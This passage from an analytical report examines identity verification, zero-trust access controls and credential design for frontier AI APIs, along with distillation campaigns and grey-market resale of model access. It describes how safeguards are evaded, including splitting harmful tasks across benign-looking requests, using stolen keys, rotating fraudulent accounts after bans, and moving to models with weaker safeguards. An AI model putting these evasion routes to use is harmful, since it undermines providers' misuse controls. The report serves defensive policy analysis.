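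The biology tiers depend even more on institutions. Ana Ruiz, the biologist with the paper-summarizing program, could not enter OpenAI's tier with only her passport. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organization's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Her laboratory would have to accept contract terms on controls against misuse by its own staff, report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, and cover certain legal costs if someone used its credentials in breach of the terms.

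That tier covers OpenAI's general models. GPT-Rosalind, part of the company's most capable range for biology, requires a separate application. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another arrangement, for "select institutions" that have service agreements with the company. In it, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

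In late August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the public Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields had to use the weaker Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government to set up access to Mythos and had enrolled the first participants. By November 25, it was inviting life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

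### Refusals without reasons

Developers have objected to the checks since they began. In April 2025, participants in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* complained about handing identity documents and facial images to a company they had not chosen. Many couldn't complete the process. One person's first attempt failed because their license photo was blurry, and every new link from OpenAI had already expired. Persona told another to contact OpenAI, which had not replied for days. A developer building a business alone began preparing to use other providers, fearing that OpenAI might one day cut off the account, and the customers who relied on it, without a reason.

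The dispute sharpened in August 2026, when people who had already passed the check lost their access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another thread on OpenAI's forum, a member reported losing the tier without notice after using it for more than a month. Support staff confirmed that a technical problem was the cause and told the member to reapply. The new application failed, and staff could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one.

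OpenAI acknowledged the error on its help page on August 20 and apologized. It wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue" in verification and removed access from affected accounts. The wording doesn't make clear whether the fault had removed legitimate members or admitted people OpenAI should have refused. OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals at that point.

Refused applicants see the message "Your identity couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time," so they can't tell whether the cause was a blurry photograph or a policy exclusion. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, an applicant posted details from their browser traffic log. OpenAI's system had marked the account as eligible before the identity check, and Persona had confirmed that the form was complete, yet OpenAI refused the application. The log suggests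 that the refusal came at or after the identity check, but it doesn't show the reason. Forum threads attract people with problems, so they can't show how often legitimate applicants fail.

By November 28, OpenAI allowed another attempt if the verification process offered one, but its support staff still could not override a decision or describe the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber program reapply after seven days and advises them to do so if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence.

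## Which parts of zero trust carry over to an AI endpoint?

An AI provider already runs most of the components that zero trust requires. Its gateway acts as the policy enforcement point, because every prompt must pass through it to reach the model, which is the protected resource. The systems that record account permissions and tier approvals act as the policy decision point. The web console where customers' administrators change settings corresponds roughly to the control plane, while prompts and answers travel on the data plane.

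Of the designs that Rose and colleagues describe, the resource portal is the closest to an AI endpoint. It is a single gateway that needs no software on the user's device. A portal has only a limited view of users' devices, and anyone can find it and try to break in or flood it with traffic. A public inference endpoint shares both problems. The provider has to publish the endpoint's address, so it can't hide the endpoint from outsiders the way a company can hide its payroll database.

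The seven tenets transfer unevenly.

| Tenet | Does it carry over? | At an inference endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every service is a resource | Yes | The provider can set separate rules for each model, feature and customer project |
| 2. Secure all communication, wherever it comes from | Yes | Requests arrive over the internet and need a credential, so no location earns trust by itself |
| 3. Grant access per session, with least privilege | In part | The provider can limit a credential to certain functions and make it expire, but can't easily limit a general model to the topics that a task needs |
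| 4. Decide by dynamic policy | In part | The provider knows the account, the address and some past use, but often has only the customer's word for a user's role |
| 5. Monitor the security of devices | No | The provider cannot see whether a customer's machine is patched or infected |
| 6. Authenticate and authorize before access, then keep re-evaluating | In part | The provider can check permissions on every call, but a long-lived key gives no fresh evidence of who is sending |
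| 7. Collect as much information as possible | In part | The provider could log everything, but privacy law and zero-data-retention agreements limit what it keeps |

Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a running model, and found that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. That readiness holds only if the company serving the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, so having the technology does not guarantee safety from a determined opponent.

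### A request to GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's restricted security model, has some of the strictest access rules of any commercial model. Suppose a bank wants a program that sends suspicious files to the model for analysis.

Most of the verification happens before the first request. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the bank submits a form, Persona emails the bank's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI runs its own eligibility checks. The bank needs approval for Daybreak Red and a second approval for GPT-6 Cyber. It must also enforce single sign-on, which sends employees' logins through its own identity system.

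The controls stay off after approval until an owner of the bank's API organization turns on Daybreak Red for a specific project, which can't be the default one. Owning the project isn't enough to change this setting. The bank then creates a key in that project and lists the IP addresses its program will call from. If the project uses zero data retention (ZDR), the bank also needs Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026. It is meant to let automated safeguards consider several interactions together without ending the ZDR arrangement.

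When the program sends a file, OpenAI applies the results of this earlier work to the new request.

| Condition | What happens in advance | What must be true on each call |
|---|---|---|
| Approved organization | Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI approves it for the tier and the model | The organization behind the key has approval for the model that the request names |
| Enabled project | An organization owner turns on Daybreak Red | The key belongs to that project |
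| Allowlisted address | The bank lists its outgoing IP addresses | The request comes from one of them |
| Access setting | A programmer adds the setting to the program | The request explicitly selects Daybreak Red |
| Safety process, under ZDR | The bank sets up Private Safety Processing | The process is in place for the project |
| Acceptable content | The bank agrees to use the model only for authorized security work | The safeguards don't block the request |

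Nobody shows an ID, signs in or touches a security key when a program calls the model. Identity proofing happened once, and each request relies on it through the project's API key. OpenAI can still withdraw permission between requests, although a change to a project's settings may need about 15 minutes to take effect.

The access setting is separate from the model's name. Selecting Daybreak Red doesn't switch the program to GPT-6 Cyber, and the bank needs approval to use that model even if its program names it. Extra permission stays off unless a request includes the setting, which follows the principle of least privilege. This protects the bank more from accidents than from attackers, who can add the same setting to their own requests.

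A thief who copies the key and uses it at home will fail the address check. An intruder who controls the bank's server will pass, because requests from that server come from an approved address with the right key and setting. An employee who quietly changes what the program does will also pass. In the last two cases, only the safeguards that examine content can still block the request.

When a request fails, the bank may not know which check stopped it. OpenAI returns an error code for some blocks under its cybersecurity policy, but in other cases the model just declines to help. OpenAI says a refusal may mean that the organization isn't eligible, the project is set up incorrectly, the credential is out of date, or the request crossed a policy boundary.

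### Why a permanent key falls short

Long-lived API keys satisfy part of zero trust. On every call, the provider can check that the key is still active and that the account has permission, and it can cancel the key at any time. The keys are weaker on authentication, because the third tenet calls for a recent evaluation of the requester, and a request with one of Anthropic's non-expiring keys may depend on a decision an employee made years ago. An organization can prevent this by setting a maximum lifetime for its keys.

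A permanent key also gives a thief more time to find and use it. In February 2025, Microsoft named four members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, the group collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter accounts with generative AI services, and resold the access. The buyers produced harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Credentials that had expired before the thieves found them would have been useless to the group. Stricter identity proofing of the account holders would not have prevented the abuse, because the accounts belonged to genuine customers.

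Permanent keys remain in use even for restricted models. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI makes available only to Daybreak Red organizations. In its getting-started instructions, AWS tells customers to generate a long-term API key and save it where their program can read it. An independent researcher needs a physical security key even for the less powerful Blue tier. The difference is partly justified, because organizations go through a separate review and AWS customers can authenticate in other ways. But AWS still steers new users of a more dangerous model toward a weaker credential.

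### Short-lived tokens

Workload identity federation replaces the stored key with an identity that a program already has. "Workload" is the engineers' term for a running program or task. Suppose the bank runs its file-analysis program on GitHub Actions, a service that runs code automatically from a repository. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes an exchange that would work as follows:

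1. GitHub gives the program a signed identity token that states which repository and branch its code came from.
2. The program sends this token to OpenAI and names the service account it wants to use.
3. OpenAI checks the signature, the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time. It then looks for a rule that the bank wrote in advance, such as one that accepts only the main branch of a particular repository. Exactly one active rule must match.
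4. OpenAI returns an access token, which the program sends with its requests instead of an API key.

The access token lasts at most an hour, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, and the program must repeat the exchange to get another. The bank can restrict the token to certain API functions. Checks on the project and the IP address still apply to every request.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a similar system in which the customer chooses an access token lifetime between one minute and 24 hours. The access token lasts for that time or for twice the remaining life of the identity token, whichever is shorter, but never less than a minute. If the customer has chosen an hour and the identity token has 10 minutes left, the access token lasts 20 minutes. By default, Anthropic also refuses to exchange an identity token twice if it carries a unique ID, so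 a thief who copies one after the program has used it can't obtain a new access token with it.

Federation also improves attribution. Anthropic introduced service accounts, which give each program its own identity and permissions, when it made federation generally available in June 2026. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) explains that the customer's audit log records every exchange and request under that account. The bank could then tell its file-analysis program from its customer-service program, which it could not do with a shared key. It still could not tell from the log which employee had changed a program's code.

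Old API keys continue to work while a customer moves to federation. If the customer leaves one in a program's environment, Anthropic's software will use it ahead of the federated identity, so a customer could configure federation correctly and still send a permanent key. Even after deleting that key, the customer may have another permanent credential, such as a cloud password that can generate new identity tokens. Anyone who stole that credential could keep obtaining access tokens for as long as it worked.

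### Tokens bound to a sender

A short-lived token is usually still a bearer credential, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires, and an hour may be enough to do harm. Engineers can close this gap by binding the token to a private key that the client program keeps, so that a copy of the token alone is useless. The token identifies the matching public key, and the server accepts the token only if the program proves that it holds the private key, either with a certificate when it opens the connection or with a new signature on each request.

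OpenAI offers part of this protection. Under its certificate option, a program presents a certificate to obtain its access token and must present an accepted certificate again when it calls the API, so a stolen token is not enough by itself. But OpenAI checks the two separately and does not bind the token to the certificate. An attacker who stole a token from one of the bank's programs might be able to use it with a certificate stolen from another, if OpenAI accepted both.

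OpenAI also doesn't check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate when it performs the exchange. If someone steals a certificate's private key, the bank can't rely on revocation to block the thief and also has to change its OpenAI settings.

The address allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber does a similar job more crudely, because it ties a key to a network rather than to one program. An outsider can't use the key from elsewhere, but another machine that shares the bank's outgoing address can. Zero trust allows network location as one factor among several, and an approved address gives the sender no access without the key and the other permissions.

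### What an employer knows and a provider doesn't

Better credentials can show that a request came from the bank's program, but OpenAI still wouldn't know what the bank knows about its own staff. If an analyst behaves strangely, a manager at the bank can ask why, whereas OpenAI has to judge from the bank's application, its contract and a stream of requests.

This makes unusual behavior harder to recognize. Rose and colleagues use a jump in record requests as a warning sign, and it is suspicious because the employer knows the routine of a human resources job. An AI provider can notice a similar jump in traffic, but it has less information to explain it. A single API key may serve one researcher or a thousand, and traffic can rise a hundredfold overnight because a customer has launched a product.

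The provider knows even less about the customer's devices. It has only narrow substitutes for the device checks that zero trust requires, such as Anthropic's test for genuine iPhone and Mac apps or OpenAI's check on the model of a Daybreak member's security key. Neither would reveal that an attacker had infected the customer's laptop and was typing prompts into a session that was already open.

Providers make up for some of this by relying on the customer. When OpenAI requires single sign-on, it leaves the bank to decide which employees may log in and how. The bank can check employees' laptops and revoke access for people who leave. The device attestations that Anthropic requires from Red Team applicants work similarly. The customer practices zero trust toward its employees, while the provider applies fewer checks to the customer.

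SP 800-207 offers a closer parallel here than that of an employer and its staff. Rose and colleagues describe two organizations working on a joint project, in which one gives some of the other's employees access to a database. They recommend a shared identity system so that the database's owner doesn't have to create and manage accounts for its partner's staff. NIST's practical guide to building these systems covers partners as well as employees. A provider and a vetted bank fit this description fairly well, but an individual who signs up with an email address and a card has no security department for the provider to rely on.

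### Why identity does not reveal purpose

Even if a provider knew its customers as well as an employer knows its staff, it would have trouble deciding which requests to allow, because a general model differs from the databases and applications that zero trust usually protects.

When a payroll clerk opens a payroll record, the employer can infer a good deal about the purpose from the clerk's role and the record chosen. The employer has already decided that the record is sensitive and that clerks need it. An AI provider can infer little about what someone will do with a model from their permission to use it, because the same model can write a poem, repair a program or explain how to break into one. The provider also can't label each answer as sensitive in advance, since the answer doesn't exist until the model produces it.

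Knowing the sender's name doesn't solve this problem. A security analyst may request exploit code to test the bank's own server, then send the same prompt with the same credential the next day to attack someone else's. The two requests differ only in what the analyst intends and is permitted to do. This is the difficulty behind Kindervag's warning about intent.

A provider therefore has to consider the content of requests, which an access system for a database can often ignore. OpenAI uses safeguards that can block a request, slow it down or send it to another model, and the model itself may also refuse. With a language model, part of the access decision thus comes after the connection opens and involves the resource being protected, whereas the architecture that Rose and colleagues describe decides access beforehand, without involving the resource.

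Content is unreliable evidence of purpose too. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards may stop an approved customer's request if it is too ambiguous to complete safely. An attacker can also divide a harmful task into parts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of requests that would each pass for ordinary research but could together suggest a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safeguards for ZDR customers judged each interaction separately. SP 800-207 calls this a singular trust algorithm. Detecting a divided task requires a contextual one, which also considers the requester's recent history.

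Providers combine the two kinds of evidence by letting approval change how strictly they judge content. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports how often different models completed a set of cybersecurity requests.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
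| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Being a verified Blue customer made almost no difference on these requests. OpenAI had evidence of the customer's identity but still refused nearly every request because of its content. Results would probably differ for ordinary defensive work, which is what Blue is for. GPT-5.6-Cyber, by contrast, was meant to be permissive and completed 19 of every 20 requests, so protection against its misuse depends mainly on approving the right organization and keeping that organization's credentials safe.

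That makes verification more important for the most permissive models, even though it reveals little about a user's purpose. An attacker who takes over an account with GPT-5.6-Cyber will meet far fewer refusals than one who takes over a standard account, where the safeguards may still block a dangerous request.

### Narrowing the purpose in advance

A provider can ask the customer to state a purpose and, once it has approved that purpose, compare later requests with it. Checking whether a request fits the approved use is easier than working out what the person wants.

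Daybreak works partly this way. OpenAI asks applicants what defensive work they want to do and which organization or workspace they will use. It then grants access only for internal security work on systems the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. OpenAI also advises new customers to begin with a narrow task and to name who will run it and who will review the results.

Separate projects make these limits more useful. If the bank has approval to analyze malware in one project, a request from that project to write a phishing email is suspicious whoever sends it. The same request from a general-purpose account would be less suspicious, because it might come from someone preparing a training exercise. The bank can also give each project its own key, so that someone who steals one key doesn't get access to the other projects.

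Federation can narrow the purpose further for automated work. Suppose the bank's rule accepts only code from the main branch of its file-analysis repository, and two employees must approve any change to that branch. A valid token is then evidence that the request came from a program that other people have reviewed. This may be better evidence of the request's purpose than the passport of the person who opened the account. But its strength depends on how the bank manages its repository, and a program that accepts free-form instructions from staff could still pass on a harmful one.

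Approved uses work best for organizations with a specific, stable task. They are much less helpful for someone who pays for a general assistant and may ask it about tax, medicine and network security in the same afternoon. A provider could require that person to declare a purpose for each subject, but most people, like an attacker, would choose whatever option made the model answer.

Even with a narrow approval, the provider can't see some facts. Daybreak customers promise to test only systems they are authorized to test, but OpenAI can't tell from a network address or a piece of source code whether they have that authorization. It could ask for a contract before each test or require the target's owner to confirm the arrangement, but for most requests it relies on the customer's promise.

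## Does verifying the account holder prevent misuse?

No one has yet published a good measure of how much misuse identity checks prevent. The best-documented cases involve organized groups that used thousands of accounts at once, often through resellers. Checking the account holder's identity is probably a modest obstacle to such groups. It may do more to discourage people who act alone and have their own names to protect, but there is little evidence for this.

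### Customers who have customers

A provider verifies whoever opens the account, often an intermediary such as a cloud platform or a model router. Routers give developers a single connection to many companies' models. An application may serve a million people through one API key. A student's question might pass from a homework app to a router and then to a cloud platform before it reaches a model, so the provider could have thorough records on the router without knowing anything about the student.

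Some people in these chains don't know which model they are using. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, according to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Anthropic found that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Even if Anthropic had verified every account holder, it would not have known who wrote the prompts.

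### Labels for end users

Providers' main answer to this problem is the end-user identifier. Suppose Ana Ruiz's website now uses an OpenAI model and has 2,000 registered visitors, one of whom keeps asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Without identifiers, all the visitors' requests reach OpenAI under Ruiz's organization. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, classifiers rate the risk of each request, and if the organization repeatedly scores high, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to GPT-5, which closes the service for the other 1,999 visitors too.

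Ruiz can avoid this by attaching a stable label to each visitor's requests. She makes the label by running the visitor's email address or account number through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then hold back one visitor's answers while it runs extra checks, or block that visitor's label from its models altogether. OpenAI currently has no way to lift a block.

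The labels can pass through several companies. Vercel, which runs a gateway to models from many providers, forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*. It does so even when a cloud platform such as Bedrock serves the OpenAI or Anthropic model. OpenRouter, a model router, instead sends a new hash that incorporates the developer's label. If the developer supplies no label, all its users share one identity, and a block that one user triggers can affect the whole account.

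How reliably a label identifies someone depends on the intermediary's checks. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them, and it asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If Ruiz accepts any email address, the blocked visitor can register again and get a new label. For people who haven't signed in, Vercel suggests using a session ID, which may last only one visit.

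A person's label also changes from one intermediary to another. The visitor Ruiz blocked can go to a different website that uses the same model. That website makes labels from its own records, so the visitor looks like a new person to OpenAI.

A dishonest intermediary can invent end-user identifiers. It could spread one customer's requests over a thousand imaginary users so that none of them stands out. The identifiers therefore help an honest company deal with a few bad users, but they don't protect a provider from a company that takes part in the misuse.

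A provider could ask for better evidence by requiring intermediaries to state how they checked each person. NIST's federation levels already rate how reliably one organization vouches for a user to another. Large platforms could probably manage this, but a small developer like Ruiz would have to start checking her visitors' documents or pay someone else to do it.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

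In February 2026, about two months before it began asking customers for ID, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges to them: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used proxy services that open accounts in bulk and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the labs' prompts with requests from unrelated customers, which made the pattern harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, the proxy services replaced it.

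Many of the prompts were unremarkable. In a typical one, the user told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The repetition revealed the misuse, because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

Anthropic identified the labs without checking passports. It used technical details of the requests to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also found that when it launched a model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

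Larger campaigns followed. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to run nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

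Anthropic had introduced selective ID checks by then, so the checks did not stop large-scale distillation, though they may have reduced it. Anthropic does not report how many of the fraudulent accounts it had asked for ID, or how many of those had passed. It may also have become better at detecting campaigns, which would make the growth look steeper than it was.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory that September. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has rejected US officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law.

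### Resellers and the models they deliver

The proxy services also serve customers other than AI labs. Anthropic found an operation running fake dating apps, and most of the operation's accounts were connected to proxy networks. Ordinary developers use these services too, partly because AI providers don't sell in their countries.

Some grey-market services in China sell Claude API access for as little as 10% of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, which reports on an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. The operators keep costs down by using stolen credentials, free trial credits and $200 subscriptions split among dozens of users. They also record what their customers send and receive. Several Chinese developers told Qian that collecting those records is the real business, and that cheap access is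 a way to attract customers.

People who buy access through unofficial resellers may not get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code behind published AI research and identified 17 of these services, which they call shadow APIs. The services appeared in 187 papers, 116 of which were peer reviewed. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

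Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. They sent each endpoint selected questions and compared the answers with the known response patterns of different models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints failed this test, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprinting can only show which model probably answered, and the other 14 services may behave differently.

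A second audit, *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found less substitution, but seven of 28 endpoints on six real platforms still did not match the model they advertised. The audit asked about facts so obscure that a model tends to repeat its own answer, right or wrong, while other models answer differently. In controlled tests, this method caught all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense for a reseller and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Checking an endpoint advertised as GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents.

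Substitution has mixed effects on safety. A criminal who pays a reseller for a frontier model may receive a much weaker one, which can limit the harm they do with it. But substitution also makes the safeguards unpredictable. In safety tests, Zhang and colleagues found that some resold endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

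A provider could investigate a reseller by buying access from it, sending an unusual prompt and searching the provider's own records for that prompt. This would identify the account the reseller was using, but not the reseller's other customers.

### What a verified account adds to the cost

A rough calculation gives an idea of what universal ID checks would have cost the labs in the February campaigns. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts comes to about 667 exchanges per account. Suppose a verified account costs $30 more than an unverified one. This is an assumption, but it is close to the price of under $30 that Tom's Hardware gives for black-market iris scans in Worldcoin, a separate biometric identity scheme. The added cost would be:

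- $30 × 24,000 accounts = $720,000 in all
- $30 ÷ 667 exchanges = about 4.5 cents per exchange

At $5 per account, the added cost falls to 0.75 cents per exchange, or $120,000 in total. At $100 it is 15 cents and $2.4 million, and at $500 it is 75 cents and $12 million. A company that trains large AI models could probably pay any of the lower amounts. For comparison, the most expensive model in Fang and colleagues' March 2026 price list cost $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word). At that price, 4.5 cents buys 9,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long article.

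The price of an account matters less if the account lasts a long time. At $30 per account, costs vary widely between campaigns, based on the 28.8 million exchanges that Tom's Hardware gives for Alibaba and Anthropic's figures for the other campaigns.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Added cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 54 cents |
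| Xiaomi, March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 11 cents |
| Three labs, February 2026 report | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | 4.5 cents |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 | 2.6 cents |
| Zhipu, ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 1.1 cents |

Most of these counts are rounded. An account may also have handled other requests outside the period Anthropic measured, which would make the true cost per exchange lower.

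The table suggests that verification works best alongside fast detection. If Anthropic had banned every account in the February campaigns after 50 exchanges, an extra $30 per account would have added 60 cents to the cost of each exchange. The labs would have needed 320,000 accounts instead of 24,000, at an extra cost of $9.6 million. If a provider takes months to notice an account, a check at sign-up adds almost nothing per exchange.

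The added cost would affect resellers more than the labs. Suppose an exchange costs 20 cents at the official price. A reseller that charges 10% of that receives 2 cents, which is less than the 4.5 cents verification would add. The reseller would have to raise its prices, make its accounts last longer or earn more from selling its customers' records.

The calculation also assumes that verified accounts would still cost $30 each however many a buyer wanted. If a provider allowed each person only one account, 24,000 accounts would need 24,000 people, and the price might rise as willing people became harder to find. According to Qian's research, recruited people have already passed document and selfie checks on behalf of others, but nobody has published how many such people there are.

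An attacker who hijacks a company account would avoid the extra cost of verification because the account is already verified. The company also pays for the usage, which can exceed $100,000 in a day, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*.

### Evidence from banks and SIM cards

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and criminals have often responded by dealing with the bank through a company. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies. They emailed more than 3,700 firms that create companies for clients, in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify the real owner. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents.

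A bank can verify a company correctly and still not know who controls it, and AI providers face the same difficulty. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Confirming the shell company's registration would not have exposed the connection, although checking its ownership might have.

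The overall results of identity checks in banking are hard to measure. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the world's anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. The estimate is based on how much money authorities recover, so it leaves out any crime the rules deterred. It also covers the whole system of reporting and investigation, not just identity checks.

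SIM registration is a simpler test, because a phone company typically checks the buyer once and then lets them use the card. In 2016 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, wrote that there was no empirical evidence that mandatory registration directly reduced crime. Its members pay for registration, so they have a reason to be sceptical, but governments that impose the rule should be able to point to some benefit. Mexico introduced a register in 2009 and repealed it about three years later, after an assessment concluded that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes.

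Unlike phone companies, AI providers can usually examine what a customer does with the service and act on it, so an ID check can support other evidence. Banks similarly monitor transactions as well as identities. An AI provider that only checked identities would have little reason to expect better results than Mexico's.

### Where misuse moves

A determined group that has trouble misusing one AI model can try another. Zhipu, known as Z.ai outside China, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's public Fable model. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Content restrictions caused that switch, but a strict ID check at one provider could have the same effect if its competitors required less identification.

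A group may not need an account. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. The records came from applications and routing services whose users may have had legitimate reasons for using Claude, so verifying those users would not have prevented this.

People can also avoid the checks by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Verification at a provider can therefore only prevent misuse that needs something the available open-weight models can't do. Those models may already be able to do everything a phishing email requires, but they may be far less capable of a difficult cyberattack, at least until an open-weight model comparable to the provider's comes out. Distillation can make that happen sooner if the lab that copies a model then releases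 its own. Anthropic adds that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Qian's research suggests that each new control has created a market for evading it rather than reducing unauthorized access overall. There is good evidence that controls have created these markets, but showing that they haven't reduced overall access would require estimating all unauthorized access before and after a control, which is hard because the market is hidden. A market for evasion can also be a sign that a control has some effect, since nobody would pay to get around a check that didn't hinder them.

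The case for verification is stronger where it makes bans last. If the provider can recognize people it has already banned, they can't open new accounts, and Alibaba's second pool would have needed thousands of new people. Anthropic now uses ID checks partly this way. It can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. A proxy service may face these checks repeatedly, though most honest customers never see one.

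Identity verification is less likely to deter organized groups. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February, and all three appear again in its September report. Identifying users deters them only if the provider, a court or an employer can punish them, and a US company has little power over a laboratory in China. The Chinese authorities have more. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, the country's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. However, the investigation concerns the potential leak rather than the copying of an American model.

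An individual in a country with an effective police force has more to lose from being identified. A student who is curious about malware, or an employee with a grudge, may well stop when asked for a passport. Those who stop rarely appear in threat reports because they never do anything worth reporting. Honest customers who don't want to show a passport also abandon sign-up, so a provider that counts only abandoned sign-ups can't tell the two groups apart.

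Strict vetting of a small number of customers has the most encouraging record so far. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected organizations, and none of the report's other misuse cases involved those models. But Anthropic had few Mythos customers to watch, and it knew much more about them than an ID card would show. Even Fable, which was open to the public, appeared in only one misuse case, a distillation case, although it had been available for less than three of the nine months the report covers.

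### How to measure the effect

Providers could use records they already have to compare how many requests verified and unverified accounts make before a ban, and to count how often banned people return. They could also report what share of confirmed misuse came directly from an account holder, from an intermediary's user or from a stolen account. If most of it came through intermediaries, better checks on those companies would probably prevent more misuse than asking additional individuals for ID.

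Comparing misuse on verified and unverified accounts can mislead, because providers tend to ask for ID when they are already suspicious. Verified accounts might then show more misuse even if the check worked well. A randomized trial would avoid this problem. A provider could take 10,000 accounts with weak signs of abuse, ask a random half for ID and monitor all of them equally. After 90 days, it would count confirmed misuse in each half, including misuse from new accounts it can link to the old ones, as well as the legitimate customers who failed the check or left. The differences between the halves would show how much misuse the check prevented and how many legitimate customers it shut out or drove away. The provider should exclude accounts that pose a serious danger, since it could not justify leaving half of those unchecked.

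OpenAI may already have the data for a rough test of whether verification prevents misuse, because its April 2025 ID requirement for o3 applied only to developers in the lower usage tiers. Developers just below the cutoff were probably similar to those just above it, so OpenAI could compare the two groups' later violations.

Outsiders can track the resale prices of accounts. If a verified account sells for $30 more than an unverified one, $30 is a fair estimate of the burden the check imposes on buyers. If the gap widened after a provider tightened its rules, that would suggest the new rules had some effect, while a closing gap would suggest that sellers had adapted. Researchers would also need to test the accounts they bought, because a cheap one may be a reseller's endpoint that serves a different model.

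Displacement is the hardest effect to measure because no single company can see all of it. When Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic's records for that model would have shown a success, but its records for Opus 4.6 would have shown new abuse, as would the other US company's records. Providers already share technical signs of distillation. To find out whether verification reduces misuse or only moves it, they would also have to share how much misuse each of them found before and after one of them changed its rules.

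## Does detecting abuse require keeping and linking every request?

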